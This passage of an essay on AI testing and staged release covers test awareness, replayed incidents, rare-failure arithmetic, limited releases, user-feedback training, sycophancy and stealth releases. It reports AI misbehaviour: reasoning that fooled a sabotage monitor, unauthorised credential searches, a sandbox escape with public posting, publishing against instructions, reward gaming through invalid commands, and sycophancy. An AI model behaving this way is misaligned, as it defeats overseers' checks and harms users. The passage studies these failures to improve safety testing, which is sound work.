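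They were correct in the simulation. Anthropic cannot tell how much of the 31% or 33% for the newer models is a reasonable response to an unconvincing test and how much would carry over to real systems. Models are also poor at recognising when systems are real. Anthropic took the records of real incidents involving Mythos 5 and the research model, cut them off just before a harmful step, and asked various models whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 correctly said yes about 65% of the time on one record and 79% on the other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 said yes at most about 22% of the time.

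These figures measure models' statements, which may not reflect what drives their actions. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might be doing harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic therefore also edited the records and let the models continue, to find out which facts changed their behaviour. Stronger hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

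For Opus 4.7, however, making the test more realistic would have mattered less than making clear what the model was allowed to do. In the unedited record, it took some action against the real company in about 69% of re-runs. Adding an official record that the company had existed for years left the figure almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. This kind of experiment is more useful than asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test, because it distinguishes a mistaken belief from a willingness to do harm.

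Mythos 5's claims about a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which checks records afterwards for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. Access to a model's reasoning usually helps testers, but it made this monitor worse. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

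Newer models generally behave better in these experiments. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The answer matters because only better training would make the models safer after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

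### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Tests can also understate a model's abilities if they end too soon. In AISI's tests, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42.6 hours. Had AISI stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures. A tester with two weeks to examine dozens of abilities would be tempted to set such a limit.

Running only a few attempts also makes it hard to tell whether one version of a model is more capable than another. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI ran two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on its earlier company network. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. More runs would show whether the difference is real, and each would cost a few hundred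 dollars or less if the costs resemble those of the Astra tests.

A test can also become too easy. Once a model passes every time, the result no longer shows how far the model's abilities exceed the level tested. The Astra models reached that point on Zero Energy the first time it was used. Anthropic's best task-based tests for the automation of AI research have also stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The blog also reports that Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, so testers can miss weak safeguards as well as strong abilities.

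In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's argument about AI research. The company shared extensive non-public data for the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If they had, the warning was not triggered when it should have been, though no catastrophe followed.

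In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. They agreed, as their best guess, that this risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

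The review was limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The criticisms are more credible because Anthropic let them stand when it could have removed them.

METR's reasoning makes it important to measure ability accurately, because a test that understates a model's abilities undermines any safety case that depends on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe. Such a case also weakens as models become more capable, so the case for July's models cannot simply carry over to their successors. A developer would then need good evidence about how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work, the parts of Anthropic's argument that METR found least convincing.

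### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by drawing them from past conversations. They take a stored conversation with an older model, cut it just before one of the model's replies, and have the new model continue from there. A person or another model then grades the new reply. Real requests contain odd phrasing, half-finished files and missing details, which invented prompts often don't. They also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

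When Treutlein and colleagues used this method with real coding conversations from Claude users, their saboteurs that were trained to be subtle committed obvious sabotage in fewer than 1% of replies. A developer replaying a few hundred ordinary conversations could easily have missed it. The automated auditor, which invented situations likely to provoke sabotage, produced clear examples from every saboteur. Replay is useful for estimating how often a fault would appear in ordinary work, but provocation is better for finding out whether the fault exists.

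Anthropic also replayed its incident records to newer models, starting just before the harmful steps, and recorded how often each model declined to continue. On the record of Mythos 5's attack, Mythos 5 itself declined about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. On the research model's record, Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. Replaying only the first record would have missed Opus 5's failures on the second.

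Replay has a basic weakness for long tasks because the new model continues from another model's decisions. It might never have reached the point where it takes over, or might have got there by a more dangerous route. Anthropic sampled only one further turn in most of these experiments and warns that the results may not reliably indicate how the newer models would behave if they started the task themselves.

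To measure how much replay improves prediction, a developer would have to forecast how often a model will show some fault, once from replayed conversations and once from invented prompts. It would then release the model and compare both forecasts with the rate among real users. Treutlein and colleagues did not make that comparison, and Anthropic replayed attacks that it hopes never to see again, so neither measured the gain. There are good reasons to expect a gain for common requests. It should be smaller for a model with new abilities, because people will ask it to do things that nobody asked of its predecessor, and the developer has no record of those requests until someone outside the company has used the model.

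## Limited releases as a form of testing

Some developers consider releasing a new model to a limited number of outsiders a safety test in itself. The quality of that test depends on how often the model fails, who notices, and how much harm a single failure does.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction r of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that n conversations all pass without a failure is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the results are:

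| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | Practically certain | 1,000 |

A test of 10,000 prompts would probably miss a fault that occurs about once in 100,000 conversations. A beta with a million conversations would almost certainly expose it, but users would encounter about ten failures.

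A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass such a test 5% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

Some failures are very rare. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing.

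A developer can run many more trials without any users if the task is short. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion answers from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, to collect examples of rare behaviour such as swearing or switching language. Each answer was at most 50 word fragments long. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the British test network, a much longer task, had a median cost of $168 a run. At that price, 100,000 runs would cost about $17 million and produce, on average, one example of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs. In a beta, customers supply the long tasks and often pay for them.

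Xun and colleagues also looked for a way to make a model show its rare behaviour more often without distorting it. None of the methods they tried was both efficient and faithful. Giving the model special instructions was efficient but produced unrepresentative examples, while further training on real examples outperformed that approach only after about a million runs of the model.

### Limits of the arithmetic

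The formula gives the chance that a failure happens, which is higher than the chance that the developer hears about it. Users are unlikely to report a hidden security flaw in code that seems to work, or flattery that they enjoy. If the developer learns of only one failure in 20, the chance that a million conversations produce at least one report drops from near certainty to 39%. A rarer fault takes longer to be reported, but on average 20 failures still happen for every one reported. Better monitoring reduces the number of people affected before the developer learns of the fault.

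Early users may also differ from later ones. If a model fails in 1% of conversations about medication doses, and these make up one in a thousand of the general public's conversations, the fault appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall, but a beta restricted to programmers might never expose it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow for such differences by giving each request its own failure probability p<sub>i</sub>. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is then 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>), and a few dangerous requests can account for most of it. They note that beta data can partly correct for unrepresentative test questions, but not for changes in what people ask over time. Attackers are a particular problem because someone with a working jailbreak has good reason not to use it during a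 closely watched trial.

Some harms are too large to risk even once. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance per conversation of causing $1 billion in damage, a beta test of a million conversations would have a 63% chance of causing that damage at least once. Developers need a way to estimate the risk of such harms without waiting for one to occur.

Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting the risk in a large set of requests from tests on a much smaller one. They measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each test request, including requests that it nearly always refuses. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend the line to forecast how likely the most dangerous request in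 the larger set is to get a harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a release needs more work, though that margin is wide for a catastrophic harm. The forecasts also depend on test requests resembling later ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

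### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". In 2019, when it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump, it initially withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and argues that learning from the current one is the way to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. For models with unacceptable risks, OpenAI would consider limiting access to trusted users or restricting the settings in which the model works.

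Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the burden of proof in this argument subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's argument is strongest if each model is only a little more capable than the one before, because a small release then risks only harms of roughly the size people have already dealt with. But particular abilities can jump between models. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the British test network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, so experience with Sol's users would have been a poor guide to what Astra's users could do.

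OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for gradual release. The company gave a limited internal group access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes looked for ways round restrictions where earlier models had given up, and it once published work on a public site against its user's instructions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited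 access, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

The incident is good evidence that real use exposes faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for public betas, because OpenAI learned this from monitored use by its own staff. A law requiring tests before the first outsider gets access would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI quickly removed the published work, but others had already seen it and built on it. That did no harm, but if the model had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have undone the disclosure.

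Engineers outside the leading AI companies also release models in stages. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software development, cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title quotes a practitioner as saying "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". The engineers in the study combine staged release with constant checks and a fast way to return to the previous version.

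### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet security requirements. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which they would have found later if Anthropic had waited longer to give them access.

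Anthropic's staff used the model first. Before allowing wide internal use, the company gave a team 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's systems. The team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a replay of a week's real coding requests and attempts to make the model steal its own weights. The team found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

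The review missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Some of these versions searched for login details they had no permission to use. In one test, a version that had been told to break out of a sealed computer did so and then, unprompted, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but some outside pilot users had already received the earlier versions.

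Anthropic explains that rare behaviour shows up only in large numbers of records, and that its automated auditor does not imitate very long tasks well. Restricting the model to a small group during the review had also reduced the variety of work it did. In any limited release, admitting fewer people protects more of the public but reveals fewer kinds of failure.

The outside testers included METR, the research group Epoch AI and government organisations. In one set of outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment.

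When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it published a system card of more than 240 pages. The accompanying *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledged errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, objects that the launch partners had received the model weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's policy required it to discuss the risks when it "publicly" deployed a much more capable model, but did not define that word. Anthropic could reasonably say that a trial with a dozen companies is not public, but the post argues that these companies run so much of the internet that a misbehaving model could do enormous damage from inside them.

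The access limit mattered a lot because Anthropic monitored partners for misuse but did not block their requests, since defenders need to do many things that look like attacks. But members of a private chat group reached the model on the day of the announcement, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The formula for rare failures gives an 86% chance of at least one leak if 2,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access.

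On 2 June Anthropic said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The safeguards may have been nearly complete on 2 June, but outsiders have no way to check whether safeguards are "highly robust".

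### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was barely limited. Google called the model "experimental" but soon opened it to all free users. It published a six-page model card about three weeks after the model first became available. Mythos Preview, by contrast, went to a few dozen organisations, and its system card, which was forty times as long, was available on the day the model was announced.

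In its defence, Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release. This is plausible, since a company can finish its tests before it finishes writing about them. But during those three weeks, users had no model card describing the model's limitations, and outsiders could not judge whether the tests had been adequate.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to Fortune, they complained that Google broke its Seoul commitments by publishing the model card late, and that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They asked Google to publish future reports on a fixed timetable and to name outside testers and the dates of their work. In reply, Google named only one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute.

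The lawmakers also wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have settled the argument over Gemini, because a free experimental model is plainly accessible to the public. It would not have covered a powerful model released only to a few important users, such as Mythos Preview in its early release to launch partners.

### Microsoft's trials in India and Bing Chat

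The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft reportedly did so without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI and against OpenAI's advice.

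Reports from 2023 support part of this account. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated a public test of Bing Chat there to November 2022 and reported complaints about its behaviour. Fortune (2023) described an Indian user whom the chatbot had insulted and told that no one would believe a complaint. These reports are good evidence that Microsoft tested a chatbot on the public in India and that the chatbot misbehaved. They do not establish which model produced those replies, and the claim about the safety board rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

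Bing Chat reached a wider preview group in February 2023 and soon became hostile or strange in long conversations, most famously with a New York Times journalist. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the journalist that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Even if that was true, Microsoft did not need a wider launch to discover this behaviour, because a user in India had seen it months earlier. Testers could probably have found it too, by holding long, unfriendly conversations.

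The Indian trial exposed the fault, but Microsoft did not fix it before the wider launch. Either the complaints did not reach the people deciding on the launch, or those people did not consider them a reason to wait. After the February incidents, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, which it could do quickly because the model ran on computers it controlled.

### Conditions for a sound staged release

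A staged release is a safety measure only if the developer has first tested for the harms that even a small release could cause, restricts access in practice, monitors what happens, has decided in advance when to stop, and can withdraw the model. California's exception for development and evaluation requires none of these precautions.

The testing needed before a limited release depends on how serious a failure would be. For moderate harms, the developer can match the size of each stage to the evidence it has. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3 in 10,000. A developer willing to accept one expected failure could then allow about 3,300 real conversations, provided the tests resemble real use. If those also go well, the next stage can be somewhat larger. Where a single failure would be intolerable, the developer instead needs tests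 showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards hold against determined attackers.

A limited release needs a real limit on access. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label did not keep anyone from using it. Effective limits include identity checks, a list of approved organisations, and a cap on the number of conversations. The cap matters because a few companies running automated agents can use a model more than thousands of ordinary users. OpenAI restricted the number of partners when it began releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but a limit imposed at a government's request does not by itself set the other conditions. The developer should also plan for a leak, given what happened to Mythos Preview.

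**Monitoring.** Users report problems too rarely and too slowly for developers to rely mainly on their complaints. Automated monitors can catch failures that users miss, especially if they examine a whole task, as OpenAI's new monitor does. The monitoring records are sensitive, so *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends removing private details and controlling who can read them. The same conversations can be valuable for training, which gives the developer a commercial reason to admit more users before it has finished checking the first users' conversations.

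The survey describes "canary" releases, in which the developer increases access gradually and sets conditions for continuing, along with automatic triggers for returning to the previous version. For example, it might stop after one severe failure or three moderate ones in the first 10,000 conversations. The developer should choose these thresholds before launch, because afterwards stopping would disappoint customers, and the developer can find reasons to explain away each incident.

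A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Going back to an older version can be harder, because other software may depend on the new one. *Reshaping the SDLC* therefore recommends recording every component of a working system so that engineers can restore them together. Switching off a model prevents further failures but cannot recover stolen data or delete what people have already copied.

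### Why downloadable weights cannot be withdrawn

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer, and deleting the original files does not affect the copies. The developer also cannot see how people use those copies, close a user's account or force anyone to install a safer version. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so OpenAI argues that anyone deciding whether to share a powerful model's weights should consider how a malicious person could modify it.

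A developer can still offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later, which would expose many ordinary faults while the developer can still correct them. Publishing the weights is still a single, irreversible step, so the tests before it have to cover modified versions of the model and attackers who will have years to improve their methods. A developer that finds a serious fault in a hosted model can stop further conversations, but the number of conversations with downloaded copies keeps growing for as long as people use them, and even a very rare failure becomes likely.

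## How early users' conversations become training data

A developer that opens a model to early users also collects their conversations and can train the next version on them. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study of privacy policies which found that six leading American companies train their models on what users type. The effect of this training on safety depends largely on how the developer decides which answers were good, and relying on users' own ratings is risky.

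### The training cycle

The developer first logs each prompt and answer. Some users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some choose between two answers. Most do neither, so the developer has to infer from their next message whether the answer was good. For example, a user who writes "no, I meant the other file" is correcting the model.

The developer then filters the records, for instance to remove personal details, spam and conversations it does not want the model to imitate. Next it trains a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how users would rate an answer. It then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, tests the result and releases it. Conversations with the new version become the training data for the next round.

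In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a training cycle that uses the hearts users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which one in ten replies had one. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and whether the user had left a heart. The researchers used these examples to train a reward model that estimated the chance that a new reply would get a heart. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on this estimate, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. One round took a day or two on 256 processors.

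A developer can also train a model on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) relies on the observation that a model often corrects itself after reading a user's complaint. It trains the model on the difference the complaint makes, so that the first answer improves. The method improved instruction-following when the training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the content of users' follow-ups helped a model answer short test questions but not longer, more complex ones.

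### How the reward follows users' preferences

When users choose between two answers, a and b, developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match users' choices as closely as possible.

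The main model then trains on this objective:

maximise: average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π<sub>new</sub> ‖ π<sub>old</sub>)

The average is over prompts x and the new model's answers y. The second term penalizes drift from the old model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. Without the penalty, training for a high score could erase much of what the model had learned earlier. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder towards the reward.

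*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this problem to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e<sup>βr</sup>, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that every answer is either flattering or frank, and that users prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer then has a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5<sup>β</sup>. If the old model flattered users in 20% of its answers, the odds start at 1 to 4, with these results:

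| Training pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% |

A mild preference among users can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Training would likewise suppress flattery if users preferred frank answers by the same margin.

The penalty offers less protection when the cycle repeats. If the developer measures drift only from the latest version, five rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 5. Each version would differ little from the last, but the share of flattering answers would rise from 20% to 65% over the five rounds.

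Shapira and colleagues show that training changes a behaviour little if the old model almost never displays it. A model that flattered in only 1% of answers would do so in about 7% at β = 5. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its earlier level.

### Whether real users prefer agreement

The 60% in the example is close to what researchers have measured, although agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site now called Arena. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time.

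Much of that preference is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer agrees with them. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's lead in the Arena votes grew to 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings that researchers collected from people in five countries to study diverse values, the more agreeable answer was 2.3 points behind on the same kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, conclude that human ratings do not always teach models to flatter, and that developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and how they balance the data. People decide for themselves whether to join a free public trial, so a developer that relies on them gives up much of that control.

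Ratings are not the only possible cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in models after only the first phase of training, though the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models at that stage.

### Why developers want real conversations

Many of the prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, came from early customers of its API. Paid contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's replies. Developers have since become more interested in users' own reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback is commercially appealing because it costs nothing to collect and satisfied users use the product more.

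Real conversations expose faults that testers missed, and they also make training more realistic. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* about Cursor, a coding tool with its own model, Composer. Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly accurately in training, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who changes instructions, objects to an edit or gives up. Training on live use removes the need to simulate the programmer, because real ones are already using the tool.

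Cursor has taken this cycle further than most companies. It collects billions of word fragments from conversations with the current version of its model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs its standard tests to catch serious regressions. This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed also improves the training, because the feedback is about the same version that Cursor is adjusting.

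In a trial that compared versions on live users, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Those are useful gains for a mature product, but neither figure measures safety, since a programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing a security flaw in it.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, since it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such behavior easier to detect, because people trying to finish a job object when the model stops helping. This argument is convincing for invalid commands, but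 much less so for faults that users like or cannot see.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for extending this approach to assistants in general, so that a deployed model keeps updating from its own conversations.

### Stealth releases

In a stealth release, a developer can collect real users' requests before revealing that it made the model. Many of these releases take place on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies. In July 2025, OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) introduced Cypher Alpha as a model from "Cypher Labs, a fictional provider", and warned that the model's creator logged prompts and might train on them.

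Three releases in 2026 were much larger:

| Code name | First appeared | Developer and model | Use | Stated terms for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | Z.ai, GLM-5 | Over 40 billion word fragments on the first day | Developer logs them and may use them to improve the model |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | Xiaomi, early MiMo-V2-Pro | Over 160 billion in the first five days | Developer logs them and may use them to improve the model |
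| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | Over 5 trillion on the busiest day | Developer keeps them but does not train on them |

The Pony Alpha usage figure comes from *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Kilo, which offered the model free in its coding tool, told users it wanted to see how they pushed the model's limits before revealing whose it was. Five days after the launch, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said the model was its own.

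It took longer to learn who had made Hunter Alpha. The chatbot did not tell journalists who its maker was when they asked, according to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, and many developers suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters' *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported that the model had processed more than one trillion word fragments by the time Xiaomi claimed it. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page still carries a notice that the provider logs all prompts and answers and may use them for improvement.

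Ox Alpha handled even more text, peaking at more than five trillion word fragments in a day, according to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026). That figure overstates the amount of new human text, because coding agents typically resend the same files and instructions at every step, but the traffic is still a vast record of how programmers use a model.

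According to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*, OpenRouter's listing stated that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. However, SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) found that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, while OpenCode, a coding agent that also offered the model, advertised that its provider kept nothing. While the developer was anonymous, users had no practical way to find out which of these terms it followed. Even under the listing's terms, the developer could learn a lot from stored conversations by looking for faults or turning them into tests.

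Some of the data may have gone to the owners of unofficial websites. Netcraft counted 80 new web domains using Ox Alpha's name before Z.ai said on 26 August that the model was its own. Some of these sites hosted chat pages that passed requests to the real model, and the sites' owners could read whatever users typed.

A stealth release gives the developer feedback that isn't influenced by its reputation. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* noted that it also brings free publicity and lets the developer see how the model performs before deciding what to announce. Researchers at the firm CTGT found that Ox Alpha's built-in instructions told it not to reveal its origin. They identified it anyway from technical traces, and found in tests that it restricted answers on a narrow set of Chinese political topics. Outsiders can therefore test an anonymous model, but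 only once it is in use.

No public safety report appears to have preceded any of the three anonymous releases. Kilo told users at Pony Alpha's launch that it was not ready to publish a full technical paper. The developers may still have tested the models privately. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a close relative of Ox Alpha, because of its hacking ability, so the company evidently considered that model's risks.

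### Private trials on Arena

Arena regularly runs trials of unreleased models as a service. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer submits a model under an anonymous label for visitors to vote on. The trial normally runs until the score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the model. It also shares conversations with the developer to help improve the model, after software removes personal and sensitive details. Arena's *FAQ* presents this as a way for the public to influence which models move forward.

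A developer may test several variants at once. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4. They object that a developer can publish the best score and discard the rest. If 27 equally good variants had scores with random errors of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Under its current policy, Arena reduces this distortion by marking a pre-release score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

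A developer keeps what it learns from early users' conversations. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. To measure the data's effect, they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising its share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made up of Arena-style questions. Because the test resembles the training data, the gain shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style questions, but not that it becomes more accurate or safer.

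Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. Arena replied that any developer may submit as many private variants as its capacity allows, and that larger companies naturally submit more. This reply addresses the charge of favouritism more fully than the concern about data.

Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry on Arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced in Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and then added the version that Meta had released to the public. A score from a pre-release trial therefore means little unless the tested model and the released one are the same.

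### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a fault in a widely used product. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

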